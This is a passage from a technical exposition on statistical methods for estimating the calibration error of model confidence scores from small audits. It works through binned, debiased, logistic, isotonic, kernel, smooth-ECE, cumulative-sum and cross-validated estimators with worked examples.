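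Taking the square root of an unbiased squared estimate also makes the L2 error too low on average, because the square root compresses high values more than low ones. In this audit the squared estimate is negative, so the auditor would have to replace it with zero before taking the root. That would suggest an L2 error of zero when the true value is 0.066. Reporting the raw squared estimate with an interval is more informative.

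### How many audits the correction saves

Kumar and colleagues worked out how many labels each estimator needs to come within 50% of the true squared error. Suppose there are $B$ confidence values and each covers at least $1/(2B)$ of the answers. Then for some constant $k$, the following sample sizes are enough to achieve this with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$n_{\text{plug-in}} \ge k\,\frac{B}{E_2^2}\log\frac{B}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{debiased}} \ge k\,\frac{\sqrt{B}}{E_2^2}\log\frac{B}{\delta}.$$

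Ignoring the logarithmic factor, going from 10 bins to 100 multiplies the required sample size by ten for the plug-in estimate but only by about three for the debiased one. The plug-in estimate is inflated in every bin, so the inflation adds up across bins. The correction leaves each bin with a random error that is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. These errors are independent and partly cancel, so their total over $B$ bins grows only with $\sqrt{B}$.

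The running example shows the same pattern. Splitting its three groups into 20 bins of five makes the plug-in estimate's inflation about five times as large. The debiased estimate still averages 0.0044, and its standard deviation rises from 0.0074 to about 0.012, a factor of less than two.

The theorems are less useful for planning an audit, because they leave the constant $k$ unspecified and describe how the required sample size grows rather than how large it must be. For the running pool, we can calculate the requirement directly. With the three natural groups, the standard deviation of the debiased estimate falls to half of the true value at about 700 audits. Debiasing is worthwhile at 100 audits, but the estimate is still less precise than it would be with 700.

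Kumar and colleagues also compared the two estimators on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used 3,000 images to recalibrate a network and restrict its confidence to a fixed set of values. The other 7,000 images formed a pool with a known calibration error. They drew samples from this pool 1,000 times and compared each estimate with the pool's known error. The debiased estimate was much closer, especially in small samples or with 100 bins per class. With ten bins the results were mixed, although debiasing avoided the worst errors. The mixed result is more relevant to expert audits, which will rarely have more than ten bins.

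The difference can affect which model a developer chooses. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues looked for the most accurate version of a network whose calibration error they could show was below 1.5%. They could use 100 confidence values per class with the debiased estimate but only 15 with the plug-in estimate, because the plug-in estimate overstated the error and made versions with more values look miscalibrated. The 15-value version had a 13% higher mean squared error.

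### Correcting the absolute error

The absolute error has no equally simple correction. Its inflation depends on both the scatter and the size of the true gap, and is largest when the gap is zero. An auditor would therefore need to know the true gaps to correct the estimate.

Kumar and colleagues propose estimating the inflation by simulation. For each bin, a program draws an artificial accuracy from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy $\bar y_b$, with variance $\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)/n_b$. It then computes the binned ECE from the artificial accuracies and repeats this many times. The simulated values are on average higher than the original estimate, because the program has added a second round of noise. The excess serves as an estimate of how much the first round added, and the program subtracts it:

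$$\widehat{E}_1 = \widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} - \bigl(\overline{\mathrm{ECE}}_{\text{sim}} - \widehat{\mathrm{ECE}}\bigr).$$

In the running audit, the binned ECE is 0.060 and the simulated values average about 0.074. Subtracting the difference of 0.014 from the binned ECE gives a corrected estimate of 0.046. The correction is about the right size, since the binned ECE for this pool is too high by about 0.013 on average. But this audit happened to produce a value slightly below the true 0.0625, so the correction moves the estimate further from the true value, and an auditor has no way of knowing this.

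Kumar and colleagues call the method heuristic and prove no guarantee for it. Its main weakness is that it starts from observed gaps, which noise has already enlarged, so it underestimates the inflation when the true gaps are small. For a perfectly calibrated model, each observed gap is pure noise, and the simulation adds independent noise of about the same variance. This doubles the variance and multiplies the average absolute gap by $\sqrt2$, so the correction removes only $\sqrt2-1$, or about 41%, of the noise floor. With 100 audits in ten bins at an accuracy of 0.8, the model's corrected error would still average about 0.06, compared with 0.10 before correction.

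If all the audited answers in a small bin are correct, the estimated variance is zero and the simulation adds no noise there. At a true accuracy of 0.9, this happens in 59% of bins with five audited answers. The correction for the squared error is also zero in such a bin, but larger corrections in other audits exactly compensate for it, which is not guaranteed for the simulated correction.

Kumar and colleagues tested the corrected estimator on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using a pool of 47,000 images and either 15 or 100 equal-mass bins. The corrected estimates were much closer to the pool's binned error than the plug-in estimates were, and the advantage was greatest in small samples and with 100 bins.

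No refinement can make the correction exact. Berta and colleagues prove this for the simplest possible audit, in which a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. The true accuracy is some unknown $\theta$, so the absolute calibration error is $|\theta - 0.5|$. An estimator can be any rule that turns $n$ verdicts into a number, and it may involve randomness. Only the number of correct answers carries information about $\theta$, so one can describe the rule by the average value $t_j$ that it gives when $j$ answers are correct. Its average over repeated audits is

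$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} t_j \binom{n}{j}\theta^j(1-\theta)^{n-j}.$$

This is a polynomial in $\theta$ of degree at most $n$, whatever the rule. The graph of $|\theta-0.5|$ has a corner at 0.5, and a polynomial can't have a corner. No rule therefore has the correct average for every $\theta$, however many verdicts the auditor collects. Berta and colleagues trace the underlying fact about polynomials to a 1946 paper by Halmos. Any method for general pools also has to handle this simple one, so no method can be unbiased for the absolute error in general.

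The squared error has an unbiased estimator because $(\theta-0.5)^2 = \theta^2 - \theta + 0.25$ is a polynomial in $\theta$. The polynomial has degree two, so an unbiased estimate needs at least two verdicts, which also explains why a bin with one audit is useless for this estimate. The L2 error has no unbiased estimator, because with a single confidence value it equals $|\theta-0.5|$, which has a corner at $\theta = 0.5$ and so is not a polynomial.

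The proof rules out only estimators that are exactly unbiased at every accuracy. An estimator can still have a bias that becomes negligible in large samples, or one whose direction is known. The difficulty arises only because the auditor doesn't know the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model is known to be overconfident at every level of confidence, the absolute error equals the overall confidence gap $G$, and mean confidence minus observed accuracy is an unbiased estimate of $G$.

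### Letting the verdicts choose the number of bins

Debiasing removes noise after the auditor has chosen the bins. Roelofs and colleagues propose limiting the noise by choosing the bins better. They assume that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and treat any fall in observed accuracy between neighbouring bins as a sign that the bins have become too small. In their monotone sweep, the auditor starts with one bin, then tries two equal-mass bins, then three, and so on, until some bin has a lower observed accuracy than the bin below it. The auditor then returns to the previous number of bins and uses it to compute the ordinary plug-in error.

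In the running audit, observed accuracy rises from 0.533 in group C to 0.680 in B and 0.917 in A, so one bin per confidence value satisfies the rule. Finer bins would have to split answers with the same confidence, and the order of tied answers would decide whether the sweep continued. The method makes more sense when most confidences are distinct. It also works poorly when the calibration curve is nearly flat. If two bins have the same true accuracy, chance puts their observed accuracies in the wrong order almost half the time. The sweep then stops at one bin, and the estimate is just the size of the overall confidence gap.

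Roelofs and colleagues argue that monotonicity is reasonable for classifiers trained to maximise the likelihood of the correct labels. The confidence that a language model writes as a number may not come from such training. For example, a model might be right less often when it claims 100% than when it claims 95%, and the sweep would treat that real pattern as noise.

To compare estimators, Roelofs and colleagues needed realistic models whose true calibration error was known. They took the published outputs of ten image classifiers, which covered four network designs and three image datasets. For each classifier, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of confidences and another to accuracy as a function of confidence. Together, the curves determine the true error and let the researchers simulate any number of answers. They drew 1,000 samples at each of several sample sizes and compared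 each estimator's average estimate with the true L2 error. Estimators that require a fixed number of bins used 15.

Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for the plain, debiased and sweep estimators. With equal-mass bins, the mean absolute bias was 0.347 percentage points for the sweep and 0.504 for the debiased estimator, averaged over classifiers and sample sizes. The sweep's advantage was clearest in small samples, and its estimates varied less. It was also better for choosing a recalibration method, matching the choice based on the reference estimate for seven of the ten classifiers rather than three.

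The debiased estimator's bias in these simulations is unsurprising. The correction is exact for the squared error, but the simulations measured the L2 error, which involves a square root. Using 15 bins can also hide some miscalibration.

The ranking reversed when Roelofs and colleagues kept the same distributions of confidence but set accuracy equal to confidence everywhere, which makes the models perfectly calibrated. The debiased estimator then had clearly less bias than the sweep. The sweep never returns a negative value, so it can't average out to the true error of zero. It also tends to choose too many bins for such models. In a separate simulation with evenly spread confidences, the best number of bins for a perfectly calibrated model was at most four, and the sweep chose more, but its choice for a badly miscalibrated model was close to the best. The better method therefore depends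 on how miscalibrated the model is, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Roelofs and colleagues consider the difference between the two methods minor compared with either method's advantage over the usual equal-width ECE.

These results date from 2022 and concern image classifiers, whose confidences vary continuously and are mostly close to 1. For language models that state round numbers, using one bin per common value determines most of the bins, and the debiased estimator applies directly.

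*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) later compared the sweep with cross-validation, also on image classifiers. Cross-validation chooses the number of bins that best predicts verdicts held back from the calculation. The study used five million synthetic images, enough to determine the true calibration curve almost exactly, and applied the bias correction of Kumar and colleagues to the binned estimates. For confidence in the top choice, the estimated absolute error was off by 0.0051 on average with the sweep and by 0.0064 with cross-validation. But the smallest test set had 1,000 images. In an audit of 100, cross-validation would have to score each candidate number of bins on the same few verdicts, and a single wrong answer could stop the sweep early.

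## Estimating the calibration curve without bins

Binning estimates the gap in each confidence range separately, without using the verdicts from neighbouring ranges. An auditor can instead fit a single curve to all the verdicts and average its distance from the diagonal over the pool. The pool's confidences are already known, so only the curve has to be estimated. A rigid curve has little noise because every verdict helps determine the whole curve, but it misses any miscalibration that its shape can't represent. A flexible curve can follow almost any pattern, including patterns that exist only by chance.

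### Logistic recalibration

The most restrictive method in common use estimates two numbers. It converts probabilities to log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and assumes that true accuracy is a straight line on that scale:

$$\operatorname{logit} a(c) = \alpha + \beta\,\operatorname{logit}(c).$$

A standard logistic regression on the audited confidences and verdicts finds the intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ that make the verdicts most likely. A perfectly calibrated model has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. If the slope is 1, a negative intercept means the model is overconfident everywhere. A slope below 1 means its confidences are too extreme, so high ones should be lower and very low ones higher. Lane, who lists the method under the name of the statistician Cox, interprets the intercept's sign the opposite way. That must be a slip, since a negative intercept lowers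 the fitted accuracy.

In the running audit the fit gives $\alpha = -0.37$ and $\beta = 0.92$. The fitted accuracies are 0.912 in group A, 0.712 in B and 0.501 in C, and their average distance from the stated confidences is 0.060. The standard errors are large, about 0.52 for the intercept and 0.26 for the slope. For a pool like this one, the slope's standard error would be about 0.47 with 30 audits and 0.15 with 300. The slope would converge to about 0.80 with unlimited audits, so 100 audits are too few to distinguish it from 1.

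Fixing the slope at 1 leaves only the intercept to estimate. The estimate is −0.50 with a standard error of 0.27, which means the actual odds of a correct answer are about 0.6 times the stated odds. For example, a stated probability of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, and the fit reduces them to about 11.5 to 1, an accuracy of 0.92.

This rigidity helps in small samples. For a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of 0.8 and 100 audits, the two-parameter fit would give an average absolute error of roughly 0.04, compared with 0.10 for ten bins.

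But a straight line can cross the diagonal only once, so the method can't fit a curve that crosses it more than once. Suppose a pool had the same confidences and group sizes as the running example, but true accuracies of 0.969 at confidence 0.95, 0.68 at 0.80 and 0.723 at 0.60. Its absolute calibration error would be 0.06, but logistic recalibration would return an intercept of almost exactly 0 and a slope of almost exactly 1, however many answers the expert checked.

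Two practical problems arise with language models. A confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the auditor has to replace it with a value such as 0.99, and the choice of replacement affects the slope. If every audited answer is correct, no finite intercept fits best. With 30 audits at an accuracy of 0.9, this happens about 4% of the time.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so the curve need not be a straight line. It fits the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared distance from the verdicts. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this curve by sorting the answers by confidence and averaging neighbouring values that decrease.

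Here are eight invented verdicts, with 1 for correct.

| Confidence | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted accuracy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm scans from left to right. The first two verdicts, 0 and 1, are in order. The verdict at 0.68 is lower than the one at 0.60, so the algorithm merges the two into a block with an average of 0.50, which is still above the 0 before it. The verdicts at 0.74 and 0.81 are both 1, but the 0 at 0.88 breaks the order. Merging it with the verdict at 0.81 gives 0.50, which is below the 1 at 0.74, so the algorithm adds that verdict to the block and the average becomes 0.67. The last two verdicts need no change.

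The eight distances between confidence and fitted accuracy add up to 1.36, so the estimated absolute error is 0.17. A single wrong answer at confidence 0.55, where the curve drops to 0, accounts for 40% of the total. Isotonic fits are often this erratic at the ends, where a few verdicts can form a block of their own.

Isotonic regression in effect sets its bins from the data. If true accuracy is the same value $a$ at every confidence, the fitted curve's mean squared error with $n$ audits is $a(1-a)/n$ multiplied by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. That sum is 4.0 for 30 audits, 5.2 for 100 and 6.3 for 300, so the curve is about as noisy as one made with four to six fixed bins. If true accuracy rises with confidence, the fit usually has more bins and more noise.

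When many answers share a confidence, the auditor should first average their correctness. In the running example, the algorithm then merges nothing, because the three observed accuracies already rise with confidence, and the estimate is again 0.06. If the audit were repeated, group C would look more accurate than group B by chance about one time in six, and the algorithm would merge them.

The method cannot detect a real fall in accuracy as confidence rises. In the pool with the bump, accuracy is higher at confidence 0.60 than at 0.80, so even with unlimited verdicts the algorithm would merge those groups and estimate an error of 0.052 instead of 0.06. That is still much better than the logistic fit's estimate of zero.

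### Kernel estimators

A kernel estimator assumes only that accuracy changes gradually with confidence. To estimate accuracy at confidence $c$, it takes a weighted average of all the verdicts, with the largest weights on answers whose confidence is close to $c$:

$$\hat a(c) = \frac{\sum_i K_h(c, c_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K_h(c, c_i)}.$$

The weight function $K_h$, called the kernel, is often the Gaussian $K_h(c,c_i) = \exp\bigl(-(c-c_i)^2/2h^2\bigr)$, where $h$ is the bandwidth. With $h = 0.05$, a verdict whose confidence is 0.05 away from $c$ counts 0.61 times as much as one exactly at $c$, and a verdict 0.15 away counts 0.01 times as much. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, point out that binning is the special case in which the weight is 1 inside the same bin and 0 outside it. Peng, Alamzadeh and Ester,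 in *Better Calibration Error Estimation for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, use overlapping groups of nearest neighbours, which widen where confidences are sparse.

The choice of bandwidth matters as much as the choice of how many bins to use. When confidences are evenly spread, a Gaussian kernel reduces noise about as much as bins 3.5 times as wide as its bandwidth. For confidences between 0.5 and 1, an estimate with a bandwidth of 0.05 is therefore about as noisy as one with three bins, and an estimate with a bandwidth of 0.01 is about as noisy as one with fourteen.

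Too wide a bandwidth makes the curve too flat. In the running audit, a bandwidth of 0.05 hardly mixes the three groups and gives an absolute error of 0.059. A bandwidth of 0.2 pulls all the fitted accuracies towards the overall accuracy of 0.80. At confidence 0.60, the fitted accuracy is 0.70, although the expert found only 53% of those answers correct. The model then appears underconfident there by 0.10, and the absolute error rises to 0.077. Fitting a sloping line or parabola within each neighbourhood reduces this flattening. The integrated calibration index, which Lane describes, fits local parabolas, each to 75% of the answers.

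Published choices of bandwidth vary. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025, on language models) uses 0.05, and *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) uses 0.1. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that a Gaussian kernel smoothed too little at bandwidths below 0.01 and too much at bandwidths above 0.1, where the ranking of recalibration methods could change. Replacing the Gaussian with another kernel changed the estimated errors but not the ranking.

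Bandwidths for different kernels aren't directly comparable. *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022) typically used a bandwidth of 0.001 for 100 points. Its kernel's spread depends on the square root of the bandwidth, so at confidence 0.8 this corresponds to a Gaussian bandwidth of about 0.013, which is still narrow for 100 verdicts.

A standard rule of thumb sets $h = 1.06\,s\,n^{-1/5}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the confidences. This gives 0.053 in the running audit and, with the same spread, would give 0.068 for 30 audits and 0.043 for 300. The rule is designed for estimating the distribution of the confidences, which the auditor already knows, so it is only a convenient default for the accuracy curve.

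The best evidence for kernels in small audits comes from Posocco and Bonnefoy, who compared estimators on 30 to 500 labelled answers. They trained 540 classifiers on synthetic data and used two million further samples to establish each one's calibration error almost exactly. For each sample size, they drew 200 small test sets and recorded how far off each estimator was in its worst 5% of cases. For confidence in the top choice, a kernel method with a similar rule-of-thumb bandwidth did best at almost every size. Above 300 answers, many estimators performed about equally well. At the smallest sizes, all were so inaccurate that Posocco and Bonnefoy advise against measuring calibration on so little data.

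### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, change what the kernel smooths and let the data set the bandwidth. They smooth the residuals $y_i - c_i$ instead of the verdicts:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K_\sigma(t,c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)\Bigr|\,dt.$$

The kernel is a Gaussian with bandwidth $\sigma$ and total weight 1. Weight that would fall outside $[0, 1]$ is reflected back into the interval. Smoothing residuals avoids the flattening problem because a perfectly calibrated model's residuals average zero at every confidence, before and after smoothing.

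Widening the bandwidth never raises $\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma$, because it lets more positive and negative residuals cancel. Exactly one bandwidth therefore satisfies $\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \sigma$, and Błasiok and Nakkiran report that value as the smooth ECE. To find it, a computer tries a bandwidth, then widens it if the error is larger than the bandwidth and narrows it if the error is smaller. In the running audit, the smoothed residuals are negative everywhere, so nothing cancels. The error is 0.06 at every bandwidth, and the smooth ECE is therefore also 0.06.

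Smooth ECE approximates the distance to calibration rather than $E_1$. This distance is how far the confidences would have to move, on average, to make the model perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.499 to half its answers, all of them correct, and 0.501 to the other half, all of them wrong. $E_1$ is about 0.5, while smooth ECE is 0.02. Changing every confidence to 0.5 would make the model perfectly calibrated, and would move each one by only 0.001. Critics call ECE discontinuous because a change this small can take $E_1$ from about 0.5 to 0. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) examines this objection.

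A milder case is the model from the discussion of cancellation, which is right 95% of the time at confidence 0.85 and 85% of the time at 0.95. Its $E_1$ is 0.10, but its smooth ECE is about 0.06.

Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that, with unlimited data, smooth ECE never exceeds $E_1$ and lies between $d/2$ and $2\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the distance to calibration. The bounds based on $d$ are wide, allowing any smooth ECE from 0.005 to 0.2 when $d = 0.01$.

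The better target depends on what the confidences are for. A user who reads 0.499 and 0.501 as "about even" loses nothing by ignoring a pattern at the third decimal. But *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases where smooth calibration error, a close relative of smooth ECE, is arbitrarily small, yet someone who takes the confidences at face value suffers a loss of 1 while someone who reinterprets them suffers none. The paper also extends earlier work showing that adding a little random noise to the confidences before acting on them restores a guarantee. $E_1$ is the more direct measure for an audit meant to tell users how far to trust a stated number, but it is harder to estimate.

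Smooth ECE still has a noise floor. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, a normal approximation puts its average at about 0.08 with 30 audits, 0.05 with 100 and 0.04 with 300. These averages are well below the floor for ten bins, because the method uses a wide bandwidth when there are few audits. When a model uses only a few confidence values, Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend ordinary binning with one bin for each value.

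### Cumulative sums of residuals

Both of the next two methods avoid estimating the curve. The simpler one sorts the audited answers from lowest to highest confidence and keeps a running total of their residuals:

$$C_k = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j - c_j).$$

*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) plots $C_k$ against $k/n$. For a calibrated model, the plot stays close to zero. It slopes downwards where the model is overconfident, and the slope between any two points is the average gap across the predictions between them. The paper summarises the plot by its maximum deviation from zero, $\max_k |C_k|$, or by its range, the highest point minus the lowest, counting the starting point at zero.

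In the running audit, the total is −0.01 after group C, −0.04 after B and −0.06 after A. The maximum deviation and the range are both 0.06. The slopes of the three segments are −0.067, −0.120 and −0.033, which are the negatives of the observed gaps. Tied answers have no natural order, so the total is best read only at the end of each group.

The method needs no bins or bandwidth, so an auditor can't tune the result. Its noise is also easy to predict. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the final total has standard deviation

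$$\sigma_n = \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(1-c_i)}.$$

In large samples with distinct confidences, chance alone produces an average maximum deviation of about $1.25\,\sigma_n$ and an average range of about $1.60\,\sigma_n$. For confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the average maximum deviation would be about 0.09 with 30 audits, 0.05 with 100 and 0.03 with 300.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the cumulative measures can distinguish any miscalibrated model from a calibrated one, while binned estimates need ever denser observations to do the same. They recommend the cumulative approach as standard practice, and *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) adopts the range for that reason.

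However, both measures underestimate $E_1$ whenever errors of opposite sign cancel. With unlimited data, the range lies between $|G|$ and $E_1$ because it is the largest total miscalibration over any stretch of confidences. For the model whose confidences spread evenly from 0.7 to 0.9 while its accuracy is 0.8 throughout, $G$ is zero and $E_1$ is 0.05. The running total climbs to 0.025 at confidence 0.8, then returns to zero, so the range is half of $E_1$. If the curve crosses the diagonal dozens of times, the range is close to zero even when every gap is 0.2.

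### Kernel calibration error

Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, compare answers in pairs. They define the measure for models that give a probability to every possible output. For a single confidence per answer, its unbiased squared form is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SKCE}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} k(c_i,c_j)\,(y_i-c_i)(y_j-c_j),$$

where the kernel $k$ gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. This extends the pair form of the debiased binned estimate, which in effect gives no weight to pairs from different bins. Like that estimate, it leaves out the self-products and can be negative.

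For the running audit, we use the kernel $\exp(-|c_i-c_j|/0.15)$, where 0.15 is the median distance between two audited confidences. The unbiased estimate from the 4,950 pairs is 0.0006. The biased version, which includes the self-products, gives 0.0020, which happens to be closer to the pool's true value of 0.0023. For a perfectly calibrated model with these confidences, the unbiased estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.0009, so neither 0.0006 nor the true value would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

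The value 0.0023 is hard for a layperson to interpret because it isn't an average number of probability points and it depends on the kernel. If the kernel's width were 1 instead of 0.15, the true value for the same pool would be 0.0035. Widmann and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no meaningful unit. They propose it mainly as a test statistic, judged by how often a calibrated model would score at least as high.

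With either the exponential kernel above, known as the Laplace kernel, or the Gaussian kernel, the measure is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. But *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proves that the Gaussian kernel can make the measure vanishingly small for models whose distance from calibration is substantially larger, while with the Laplace kernel the measure tracks that distance. This is a good reason to prefer the Laplace kernel for an audit.

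### Binning as a fitted curve

Kängsepp and colleagues connect these methods to binning with what they call the fit-on-the-test view. An evaluator chooses a family of curves, fits one to the test verdicts, and measures the fitted curve's average distance from the diagonal. Any recalibration function can therefore be used to estimate calibration error.

They prove that the ordinary binned ECE is one of these estimators. Its family consists of curves that rise at 45 degrees within each bin and may jump at the boundaries. In each bin, the least-squares line passes through the point given by mean confidence and observed accuracy. Because this line is parallel to the diagonal, the distance between them equals the bin's observed gap everywhere in the bin. The usual ECE thus assumes a curve few people would choose deliberately, in which accuracy rises exactly as fast as confidence within a bin and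 then jumps at an arbitrary boundary.

Each of these curves is fitted to the verdicts, so it follows some of their scatter, which the error estimate then counts as miscalibration. A smaller family of curves reduces this overfitting but may exclude the true curve.

The table shows the noise alone. It assumes confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and a true accuracy of 0.8 at every confidence. Each row gives the approximate root-mean-square distance between the fitted and true curves, treating accuracy as constant within each of the ten bins.

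| Fitted curve | 30 audits | 100 audits | 300 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, intercept and slope | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Isotonic | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Ten equal-mass bins | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

In experiments by Kängsepp and colleagues, Platt scaling, a two-parameter logistic fit, was more accurate than isotonic regression and 15 equal-mass bins with 1,000 test answers, but less accurate than both with 10,000. They measured each fitted curve's average distance from the true one on image classifiers that had already been recalibrated. With 1,000 answers, the distance was 0.0109 for Platt scaling, 0.0130 for isotonic regression and 0.0133 for the bins. With 10,000, it was 0.0069, 0.0060 and 0.0066 respectively. The best family at both sizes was a continuous line made of a few straight pieces, at 0.0080 and 0.0046. The noise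 in the table suggests that restrictive curves have an even larger advantage below 1,000 answers.

A good curve doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the calibration error, because mistakes in different parts of the curve can offset each other when averaged. In one example from Kängsepp and colleagues, the piecewise-linear curve was about half as far from the true curve as the binned one (0.020 against 0.040). Yet the binned estimate of the total error was off by 0.0024, and the piecewise-linear estimate by 0.0045. The binned estimates also had a bias correction, which nobody had yet worked out for the piecewise-linear fit.

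### Choices below 100 audits

With about 30 audits, an auditor can estimate only one of the three targets, the overall confidence gap, with tolerable noise, and even that estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.07 at an accuracy of 0.8. A logistic fit with the slope fixed at 1 turns the same information into a correction that applies at any confidence. As the number of audits approaches 100, it becomes reasonable to estimate the slope as well, if the auditor reports its standard error with it.

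If the model uses only three or four confidence values, the accuracy at each value is more informative than any smooth curve. If its confidences are spread out, a kernel curve with a bandwidth of 0.05 to 0.1 is reasonable as a plot, and the cumulative plot shows the same verdicts without needing a bandwidth. Smooth ECE is a reasonable single-number summary as long as the auditor doesn't present it as $E_1$. Isotonic regression and narrow kernels are too noisy at this sample size to use for the main reported estimate.

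The auditor should choose the method before seeing the verdicts, since trying several and reporting the lowest estimate would add a bias that no formula here corrects. Agreement between methods does not confirm an estimate. In the running audit, the logistic fit, isotonic regression, smooth ECE and the maximum cumulative deviation all give 0.06 because every group looks overconfident, and in that case each method reduces to the overall gap, including its chance error. Checking a fitted curve against verdicts not used to fit it would be a better test, though it leaves fewer verdicts for the fit.

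## Using held-out recalibration to bound the error from below

An auditor can fit a recalibration function, which maps stated confidence to estimated accuracy, on some of the verdicts and test it on the rest. If the function predicts the remaining verdicts better than the stated confidences do, that is evidence of miscalibration, and the size of the improvement estimates the calibration error. On average, this estimate never exceeds the true calibration error, whatever function the auditor fits, whereas binned ECE usually does in a small audit.

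### Calibration error as avoidable loss

The Brier score's split into squared calibration error and scatter works for any stated probability. If the model stated $q$ for all answers with confidence $c$, its average squared distance from their verdicts would be

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-y)^2\bigr] = \bigl(q-a(c)\bigr)^2 + a(c)\bigl(1-a(c)\bigr).$$

The scatter doesn't depend on $q$, so the best choice is $q = a(c)$. Stating $c$ instead costs an extra $(c-a(c))^2$. Averaged over the pool, that extra cost is the squared calibration error:

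$$E_2^2 = \mathrm{Brier}(c) - \min_g \mathrm{Brier}\bigl(g(c)\bigr),$$

where the minimum is over all functions $g$ of the confidence. In the running pool, stating the true accuracies would lower the Brier score by 0.0044.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove this identity for every proper loss, meaning any loss whose average is smallest when a forecaster states the true probability. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use the same difference as a practical measure, which they call calibration loss. An older version from speaker verification fitted the recalibration function to the test data, but Ferrer and Ramos recommend fitting it to separate data.

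The auditor doesn't know the best function and has to use a fitted one. The Brier score then improves by

$$E_2^2 - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \bigl(g(c_i)-a(c_i)\bigr)^2,$$

so the estimate falls short by the squared distance between the fitted curve and the true one. Kängsepp and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider family of losses, in which any reduction in expected loss equals the reduction in distance from the true curve.

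The formula assumes that the auditor scores the function on verdicts it was not fitted to. In the running audit, fitting one accuracy per group and scoring those accuracies on the same 100 verdicts gives an improvement of 0.0049. This equals the plug-in estimate of the squared error, so it has the same upward bias.

### A separate loss for each confidence

No single proper loss gives the absolute calibration error. With a smooth loss such as the Brier score, the excess loss from a small miscalibration scales with the square of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For the excess loss to be proportional to the gap itself, the function that generates the loss needs a corner at the stated confidence, and one function can't have a corner at every confidence.

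In *V-ECE*, Berta and colleagues therefore use a different loss for each confidence, with the corner at the answer's own confidence. They build on *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, in which Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) studied prediction sets meant to contain the right answer at some fixed rate, such as 90%, for every kind of input. Braun and colleagues needed a corner only at that rate.

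The resulting estimate is simple to compute. Each held-out answer contributes

$$t_i = \begin{cases} c_i - y_i & \text{if } g(c_i) < c_i,\\ y_i - c_i & \text{if } g(c_i) > c_i,\\ 0 & \text{if } g(c_i) = c_i,\end{cases}$$

and the estimate of $E_1$ is the average of these terms. The function only decides the sign of each residual. If it correctly finds the model overconfident at $c$, the terms there average $c - a(c)$, which is the gap the auditor wants. How far the fitted value lies below $c$ makes no difference.

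The bound on the squared error is more sensitive to inaccurate fitted values. The table shows the average result for different fitted values when answers have confidence 0.80 and true accuracy 0.70.

| Fitted accuracy | Absolute error found (true value 0.10) | Squared error found (true value 0.0100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.0019 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.0800 |
| 0.81 | −0.10 | −0.0021 |

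A wrong sign lowers the estimate by twice the gap, because the estimate subtracts the gap instead of adding it. But a fit is most likely to get the sign wrong where the gap is small, so the estimate drops only slightly there.

Binned ECE is the same average of signed residuals, with every answer in a bin given the sign that makes the bin's total positive. Because that sign is chosen using the same verdicts that are being averaged, chance scatter biases binned ECE upward.

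### The cross-validated procedure

Setting aside half of 100 verdicts for testing would waste many of them. Cross-validation lets every verdict serve for both fitting and testing, though never for both at once. Berta and colleagues use five folds, or parts:

1. Divide the audited answers at random into five folds of equal size. The auditor may balance the folds by confidence but must not look at the verdicts.
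2. Set one fold aside and fit the recalibration function to the other four.
3. For each answer in the fold set aside, compare the fitted accuracy with the stated confidence and compute $t_i$. For the squared error, compute $(c_i-y_i)^2 - (g(c_i)-y_i)^2$ instead.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside in turn, then average over all the answers.

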